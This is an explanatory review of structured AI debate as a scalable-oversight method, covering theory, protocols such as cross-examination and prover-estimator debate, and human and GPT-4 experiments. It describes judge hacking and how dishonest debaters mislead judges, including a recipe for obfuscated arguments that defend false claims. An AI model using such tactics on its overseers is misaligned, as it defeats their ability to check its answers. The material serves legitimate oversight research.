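# Structured AI debate: what separates a debate that entertains from one that yields reliable answers

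## What a structured AI debate is and how its usefulness is measured

A structured AI debate is a procedure for choosing between competing answers to a question. Two AI models, called the debaters, argue for different answers under fixed rules about turns, length and evidence. The debaters are usually large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A judge, who can be a person or another model, then reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*.

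Debate was proposed for a problem now called scalable oversight, which is how people, or weaker models that people trust, can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gave the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. The suggestions are of little use if nobody can tell the good ones from the bad. Debate is meant to make this easier by having a second model look for errors in the first model's answer.

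Structured AI debate was invented mainly as a training method. Developers already train assistants on human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the assistant learns to produce outputs that score well. In training on AI feedback, a model does the scoring instead of people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says that human labels are expensive and that machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. In debate training, the score comes from the judge's verdict.

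Debate therefore depends heavily on the judge. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of being right. If a judge tends to believe the longer speech, training will produce long speeches. Advanced systems may also learn to exploit human weaknesses such as prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

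### One question, from opening speech to verdict

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes an example transcript of a debate about a science-fiction story. The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both candidate answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, which is correct, they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

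Both debaters can read the full story. The judge, in this case a person, sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write. In each of three rounds, the debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each, so they can respond only to arguments from earlier rounds. A software tool marks the quotations that match the story word for word.

Debater A opens with Eddie's remark that there must be some uranium around, a line saying the two had searched for most of the morning, and the proposal to eat their sandwiches and go home. Debater B opens with a long passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. A judge who read only B's speech would have little reason to doubt it.

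In the rebuttals, Debater A points out that the explanation takes place at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. Debater B answers that the hike was also an educational journey, and quotes more of the same explanation without addressing when Eddie gave it. In the last round, A repeats the point about the timeline, and B argues instead that Teena keeps learning from Eddie throughout the story, which is a different claim from the one in answer B. The judge chooses A with 85% confidence and cites the dinner conversation as a reason.

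The quotation tool checks only whether the quoted words appear in the story, so the judge needed an opposing debater who had also read the story to point out when a quotation came from the wrong scene.

Other debates use different formats. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge states the odds before anyone argues, questions the debaters between rounds and decides when to stop. In Bowman's version, the judge may stay at 50–50 if the side that has clearly argued better has still not made its case. Some debates consider only one answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic, a debater whose task is to assess or attack another model's answer. The judge reads the solution and the critique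 and decides whether the final answer is correct. In a longer version, the first copy can reply.

### Who picks the sides, and who knows more

In the Teena debate, the experimenters told each model which answer to defend. Assigned positions like these guarantee that one debater always argues for the false answer, whatever the model would have answered if asked directly. With open positions, the debaters choose, as in the original proposal, where each debater stated its own answer and the two answers could be the same. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a halfway form, in which one debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly and the other defends the opposite one. Assigned positions are convenient for testing a judge, but open positions are closer to real use, where the errors that matter are the ones a model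 makes unprompted. Those errors probably cluster on the harder questions.

Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over the judge. One is an information gap, as in the Teena debate, where the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. The other is a capability gap, where everyone has the same material but the debaters are better at the task. Carro and colleagues rely on a capability gap by having a strong model debate scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, with lay people or weaker models as judges.

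How far a debate experiment's results generalize depends partly on whether the judge lacks information or ability. A debater can close an information gap by quoting the right sentence, but there may be no such sentence when the judge has trouble following the reasoning itself. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore argues that a missing text is a poor stand-in for missing ability, since a sophisticated enough lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked along which dimension the debaters know more. The answer may be different for a reading test than for a task like wiring a house.

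### Three things that share the name

The debates described so far are judged and end in a verdict. Researchers also use the word "debate" for a multi-model discussion. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced the pattern, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it step by step. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question and give their reasons. Each then receives the others' responses, or a summary of them, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer becomes the result. The models don't have to oppose each other or convince an outside judge. The result therefore depends on agreement among the models instead of a judge's verdict, and agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a mistake from the start.

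The third use of the word "debate" is for an exchange staged for an audience, with no test of who is right. In *Manufacturing debate*, Coyne (2024) describes relaying messages by hand between ChatGPT and Claude. The two agreed on everything and added facts and opinions, so he created a disagreement by telling one to argue that AIs talking to each other are good for society and the other to argue the opposite.

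The same is true of the Teena debate, but a debate with assigned roles can still be more than theatre. The Teena debate has a correct answer, so the experimenters can check the judge's verdict against it. In a product such as Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, models vote "Useful" or "Funny" on a matter of opinion, so there is no correct answer to compare their votes with.

### Productive and entertaining

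A debate is productive if the people or models who use it reach correct conclusions more often than they would with a method that takes fewer resources, and if the improvement justifies the extra resources. It is entertaining if people enjoy it. A debate can be one without being the other, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose 100 people are split into three groups and asked whether Rome or New York lies further north. The answer is Rome, by about one degree of latitude, but many people get this wrong because New York has colder winters. The first group watches two models trade jokes about cold weather, the second reads a plain exchange between two debaters, and the third looks at a map. In the plain exchange, one debater gives the two latitudes, the other objects that New York is colder, and the first replies that temperature depends on more than latitude.

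| Route | Correct, of 100 | Enjoyed it, of 100 | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 40 | not asked | 5 seconds |
| Comic exchange | 41 | 90 | 3 minutes |
| Flat exchange | 93 | 12 | 1 minute |
| Looking at a map | 97 | not asked | 20 seconds |

The comic exchange entertains people but leaves them about as wrong as before, while the flat one bores nearly everybody and corrects more than half of them. The flat one still isn't productive for anyone who can check a map, which is faster and more accurate. Whether a debate is productive always depends on what else the judge could have done.

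Experiments therefore need something to compare debate with. The simplest comparison is direct answering, where the judge answers the question without hearing any argument. The usual one is consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that is right half the time. The judge may ask it questions. In a sample session from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant insists that a program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asks which program and which player, gets vaguer replies each time, and rejects its answer.

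Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert is openly dishonest half of the time and the supervisor has no help. They also doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would see as much argument per round as in a debate. Consultancy is still an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who hears an unopposed case for a falsehood may well do worse than one who hears nothing. A debate can then beat consultancy without improving on direct answering, in which case it is not productive by the standard above.

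Carro and colleagues instead compare each judge's answers before and after the debate. This shows both how many judges the debate corrected and how many it misled. If a debate corrects 20 judges out of 100 and misleads another 20, 40 judges have changed their answers but overall accuracy is the same.

Persuasiveness needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Khan and colleagues distinguish a debater's win rate, the share of verdicts in its favor, from judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. If a debater defended only false answers and had a win rate of 90%, the judge's accuracy would be 10%.

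Then there is the cost. If debate raises accuracy from 80 to 85 correct answers in 100, and each debate costs ten cents more than the cheaper route, 100 debates cost ten dollars extra and yield five more correct answers, at two dollars each. That is cheap for a medical question and silly for a pub quiz. Michael and colleagues built a trade-off of this sort into the judge's score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

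Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. With no continuation, full confidence in the correct answer scores 0, the maximum, and 70% confidence scores about −0.51. Each additional round subtracts 0.05, so continuing from 70% improves the score only if p rises to roughly 72.5% or higher. The judge doesn't know which answer is correct, so in practice the judge does best by giving honest odds and stopping once another round seems unlikely to help much.

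### Why the test questions have known answers

All of these measures except the win rate require knowing the correct answer, so experimenters pick questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Many use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds' access to the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. They used only fiction, so general knowledge gave the judge almost no help. A model judge may have been trained on the material. Direct answering helps to detect this, because a judge that does well with no story and no debate probably already knew the answer.

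It is odd to test debate on questions with known answers, since debate is meant for questions without them. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems with checkable answers, but in the debate runs they keep those answers out of the training and use them only to measure how well the judge is doing. They point out that if such answers were available in real use, one would train on them directly and not need a judge.

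Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, also objected in Quanta Magazine that the tests had clearly right and wrong answers, while many questions that people care about do not. A good score on QuALITY is not evidence that debate helps with those questions. Even for questions of fact, Bowman's plan depended on judges' skill carrying over from one field to another, which he called a big open question in 2023. He planned to train judges extensively in fields where somebody can check the answers and then rely on them in harder and stranger fields where nobody can.

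## Why refuting a false claim can be easier than defending it

For debate to help with questions whose answers nobody can check, the procedure has to favor the truth. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that attacking a false claim in a debate is easier than defending it.

In their version, the debaters take turns making short statements. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither can benefit from letting an opponent's mistake pass.

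The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope training will settle into both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would give the opponent something to attack. A developer could then skip the debate when using the model, since its first answer would already be able to survive attack.

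"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses because she has admitted she can't defend Alaska.

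A debate about Alaska and Bali follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, so nobody has to list everything there is to know about either place. If both debaters make their best available move at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't evaluate two professionals' moves but can count the score at the end.

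An attacker can refute a claim by finding one wrong step in the argument for it, while the defender has to be right at every step. Irving and colleagues want judges to apply this rule strictly, unlike in competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. The rule needs care when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. They would then have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it.

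### What a debate could settle in principle

To find out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and asked which questions a debate could then settle. They used complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they need. The program has to finish in polynomial time, which means the number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The problems that such a program can solve alone make up the class P.

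Now suppose that one model gives the program an answer and a proof, and the program only checks the proof. The program can then also handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, solving a very large Sudoku may take ages, but checking a finished grid is quick.

A debate between two perfect players can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly. A computer can try the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, but there are astronomically many of them. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

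The proof is short. Write q for the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the debaters' statements, and H for the judge. Alice can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The correct answer is yes exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge answers yes. A known theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with a number of turns that is polynomial in the length of the question. If the correct answer is no, Bob has winning replies.

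The result assumes that both players always find those statements, which could take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. It gives them hope that a weak judge won't limit what strong models can achieve.

### The experiment with digits and pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The debaters had access to the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, received only a few pixels. Given randomly chosen nonzero pixels, the judge classified 59.4% of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

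In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter, and the judge picked the more likely of the two digits. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The liar could choose whichever of the nine false digits worked best, but had to announce it in advance. When the experimenters dropped this rule and counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. About half of the gain in accuracy with six pixels, and more than two-thirds with four, therefore depended on making the liar commit to one digit.

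The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations for each move and had full access to the judge. The experiment is therefore evidence about nearly perfect players facing one simple judge. It did not test whether training would produce such players.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob may call it a blade of grass, and Alice can answer that grass would also be green just above or below. The dispute narrows to the color of one pixel. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult.

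### A false total, halved ten times

The same narrowing works for long calculations. Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting prime numbers. In a smaller, invented example, a ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to 500,000. Alice claims the total is 500,007, and Bob disputes this. The judge doesn't have time to add up all the entries.

Alice must first state a total for each half of the ledger. The two totals must add up to 500,007, or she loses at once. Since the true total is different, at least one of them is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then does the same for the two parts of that half, and they repeat the process. After ten halvings, only one of the 1,024 entries is left.

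| Halvings so far | Entries in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 500,007 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 251,007 | 251,000 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 124,307 | 124,300 |
| 5 | 673 to 704 | 15,487 | 15,480 |
| 9 | 699 and 700 | 912 | 905 |
| 10 | 700 | 415 | 408 |

The judge looks up entry 700, finds 408 and rules for Bob. This took ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions, and a ledger twice as long would need only one more halving. Alice gains nothing by spreading the extra 7 over both halves, because Bob then has two false totals to choose from. If her total had been true, she could have given true totals at every halving, and Bob would have ended at an entry she had reported correctly.

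The example depends on several assumptions:

- The judge can check that the parts make up the whole. Here that takes one addition per step.
- Bob knows at every step which part is false, because he has added up the entries himself or has some other way to tell.
- Alice's statements are exact. She can't claim later that by "the second half" she meant entries 512 to 1,023.
- The judge can look up the last disputed point and reads it correctly. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.
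- A single false entry is enough to sink the claim.
- Bob wants to win and has no deal with Alice.

### People who argued for the wrong answer

Some of these assumptions failed as soon as people tried debating harder questions. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people played the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose such a high target because honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage if the theory is right.

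In free-form debates it had no such advantage. Judges didn't reliably find the right answer, even though they were smart and motivated, could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections were still open. In the ledger example, Alice can't do this, because she has to state two numbers. The team therefore gave the debates a similar structure. Each debater supports a position with a few short claims, and the opponent objects. The next round deals with only one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

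Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which half of the argument was under attack. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the trick.

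The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made a claim. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose a meaning for the claim to suit later arguments.

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The argument narrows to the claim that two primes lie between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the primes up to 5. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime is 7. The copy of the dishonest debater has to choose one meaning, and the honest debater can then attack whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false.

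In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where proofs of "yes" answers may need to be exponentially long. The team's impression was that it also helped in practice. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters instead go back and replay the debate when an answer is surprising.

### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination forces Alice to be exact, but it doesn't help Bob if he can't tell which part of her argument is false. Suppose Alice took all her totals from a spreadsheet in which someone had typed 415 instead of 408 for one entry, and she doesn't know which. Both debaters have seen a bank statement that shows a total of 500,000, so both know her total is wrong, but neither has time to add up the ledger.

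Alice states two half-totals, one of which is false, and Bob has to guess which. If he guesses right, he has to guess again between two quarters, and so on. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If he guesses wrong even once, he ends up at an entry that Alice reported correctly, and the judge rules for her. Spot checks don't help much either, since the judge would have to look up 512 entries to have an even chance of finding the wrong one.

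Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) calls this an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the effort available. Bob can point to the bank statement, but the bank also added up a long list of payments, and Alice can say there must be an error somewhere in it. The judge sees two long arguments, and almost any step that anyone checks in either one turns out to be right.

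Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 as one illustration. It is a very large number that mathematicians can prove is a product of smaller primes without knowing those primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false. An opponent who could reliably tell which one could find the factors, but this is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, since the honest proof is visibly simpler. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary.

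They also describe how to make such arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition is false. Nobody can tell which one is false without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

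As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They give a few worked examples but don't report how often judges fell for them, so their work shows that the problem occurs without measuring how common it is. They also found honest arguments hard to tell apart from obfuscated ones. In one comparison, each honest argument already had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favor the honest side.

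Experts can struggle to prove a claim to a layperson because the way they know it often differs from any argument the layperson could follow. A physicist may see at once, from long experience with similar problems, that an approach is wrong and still be unable to prove it step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes a similar point about AI systems, whose own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to write out. The debaters can then explore only part of the long version, and they may not know which part contains the error.

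This removes most of the advantage debate had under the 2018 theorem. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have to work in polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random checks. A model could justify those answers without an opponent by writing out a complete proof for the judge.

### Writing the whole argument down

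One remedy is to make Alice write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less effort than that, hence "doubly efficient".

In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. In the ledger example, Alice would have to write down every entry and every running total. Bob could then compare her list with the ledger line by line until he reached entry 700. This takes him about as much work as an honest Alice would do, so the protocol gives him the time he lacked when he was guessing between halves.

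Many steps in real arguments call for human judgement. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must state how likely people are to agree that the flaw is there, say 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at only this study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review.

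This requires an assumption about how small errors add up, because a review may combine hundreds of judgements, and a slight shift in each could reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume there is a number K such that, if the probability of a yes changes by at most d on every question put to the raters, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times d. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of K.

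Even when K is 1, the published protocol asks raters for 192 × 150² × log 100 answers about the disputed step, or about 20 million. It needs that many because Alice loses if her estimate differs from the raters' share by 1/600 or more. With that many answers, the theorem still guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises it. "Constant" means that the number of answers doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be too large to be practical.

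The protocol also works only if there is a complete argument that a person could check, given enough time. An AI system may be able to answer a question correctly without being able to write such an argument.

The 2023 paper gives a reason for using two debaters. Well-known theorems show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak judge of very hard results, but they fail in general when the calculation depends on human judgement that nobody can write as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops single-prover protocols for such tasks, so competition may not be necessary for all of them.

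### Making Alice find the error in Bob's doubts

Writing everything down gives up the main advantage of halving, which is that nobody has to go through the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with code review. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that one function returns a wrong value. They narrow the disagreement to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the code. If the first debater had to answer every possible objection in advance, they would need to document how and why every piece of the code works.

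This protocol still narrows the debate but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the ledger with the typing error, Bob can give each half-total a probability of 1/2. Alice would have to show that one of them should have a different probability, but she can't because she doesn't know where the error is either. So an error that nobody can find now counts against the person who made the claim.

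Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more effort than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. He does this by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself, so the proof requires her strategy to be fixed before he chooses his own. An honest Bob then wins on average against false claims, including obfuscated ones.

An honest Alice has a harder time. She is guaranteed a way to win only if she can split her claim into parts that she can settle and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. A long sum isn't stable. Suppose Alice has the right total this time, but Bob puts the chance that each entry is right at 99.9% instead of 100%. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,024 entries are right falls to about 36%. Each of his estimates is too close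 to the truth for Alice to expose easily, but together they make a true claim look more likely false than true. But the claim that the average entry is above 300 is stable, because the true average is about 488 and a few wrong entries would hardly change it.

When Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the right way to err, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the precise combination of many rough judgements. But a method that rejects too many true claims is of little use, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many real questions have stable arguments. A safety case built on debate (discussed in "Training models to debate") also depends on enough real questions having them.

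Stability has also been hard to define. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one subclaim is given others. Co-authors Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### How much of the transcript the judge has to read

All these protocols are meant to save the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate a judge could read and still reach the right verdict. They define the debate query complexity (DQC) of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide it correctly in every case. The transcript can be much longer.

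They treat a calculation as a circuit of s gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge needs log₂ s bits to read which gate Bob means, and three more for the output and two inputs of that gate:

DQC ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit of 1,024 gates, this comes to 13 bits, and for a billion gates, about 33. No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n of them. Choosing which bits to inspect at random lowers that minimum by at most about three.

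The paper extends the result to every problem that a debate with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time judge can decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize this as around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, whatever the complexity of the problem. Their theorem gives a weaker bound, a multiple of log n that depends on the size of the circuit the judge would otherwise have to run. If that circuit has n² gates, the bound for a million bits is 43 queries, which is still very small.

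This assumes that Bob can find the faulty gate. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debate between debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, and also ask whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts. Counting bits is also a poor way to measure how much a human judge must read. In OpenAI's experiments, judges decided on the last round alone but sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand its claims.

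### The judge that the theorems assume

All these results need a judge that gets the final step right. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a polynomial-time program that never makes a mistake. In the work on query complexity, the judge is even simpler. It looks up a few bits and applies a fixed rule, with no human opinion involved.

Doubly-efficient debate gives human judgement a larger role. Its theorems treat that judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any yes-or-no question without revealing how. The answers may vary at random, as when raters disagree, but the protocol treats the long-run share of yes answers as correct. The debaters must also be able to predict the answers accurately. Prover-estimator debate also uses an oracle, and its main results cover problems where a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check with the oracle's help. *How to Have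 a Sensitive Debate* (2026), from the same line of work, likewise models human judgement as a function that returns 0 or 1 for each question.

Random disagreement is easier to handle than a consistent mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions. The ledger example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the judge reads 1,023 entries correctly but always misreads the 408 at entry 700 as 415. A random check would almost never land on that entry. But if Alice knows about the mistake, she will put her extra 7 there. Bob then correctly leads the judge to entry 700, but he loses because the judge reads it as 415.

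Irving and colleagues worried about a human version of this in 2018. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, so the outcome of a debate may depend on a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge refuses to believe.

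## What a judge can learn from the debaters

A judge who has seen all the evidence and made every check they can gains nothing from a debate, and may be talked out of the right answer. A debate helps only if it gives the judge something new and usable. This can be hidden evidence, like the dinner conversation in the Teena debate, or a check that the judge could have made but wouldn't have thought of. In the ledger example, the judge could have looked up entry 700 at any time, and Bob helped by pointing to that entry.

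Researchers began with debates in which evidence is hidden from the judge because these are easy to set up. Helping the judge find a useful check is closer to the purpose of debate, since people who use AI systems can often see the whole answer and still can't tell whether it is right.

### Short debates that didn't help

The first written debates on reading questions did not help judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

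The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They had either the story alone, which was about 5,000 words long, the story and snippets, or the story, snippets and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and snippets, so adding the arguments didn't help. In a later survey, workers who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no clear difference.

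A snippet saves a hurried reader from searching 5,000 words. The arguments mostly left the judges to choose between two debaters they didn't know, and a quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore had ten writers produce counter-arguments to the existing arguments. They also picked the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes per judgement. With the story and snippets alone, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained the rest. After they had also read the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the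 debate helped. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, because a sample of the arguments was rated above 7 out of 10 on average.

In both experiments the judges could open the story themselves, so the debaters' only advantage was that they had spent longer with it.

### Human debaters and a story the judge couldn't read

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, alternated between debating and judging. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Software verified the quotations, as in the Teena debate. On average, one round could reveal at most 1.8% of the story.

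The researchers ran the same test with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of the human debaters. The judges were always people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
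| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who states 50–50 odds and leaves immediately scores −1 under the scoring rule given earlier, so only the debates between people were worth the judge's time.

Nearly all judges started close to 50–50, so answering directly would have been little better than guessing. Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Debate therefore raised judges' accuracy most of the way from chance to that maximum.

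Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is less certain. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. The experimenters also added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed in the meantime. They ran partial checks for this, but didn't assign sessions to the formats at random from the beginning.

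The judges' errors in consultancy show why an opponent was useful. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent had read the same story and had a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

Judges could also learn from what an opponent left unchallenged. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did, and by the end had revealed 5.8% of it on average, compared with 3.5% in debates. Judges still learned more from the debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. A consultant has to back up every claim with quotations because nobody else can expose a false claim.

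GPT-4 performed poorly as both a debater and a consultant. In debates, about 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, so extra rounds often gave the judge nothing new. As a consultant, it was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, because catching it in a lie told them its answer was wrong, while a clumsy defense of the correct answer left them in doubt. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that later models debated better on the same kind of question.

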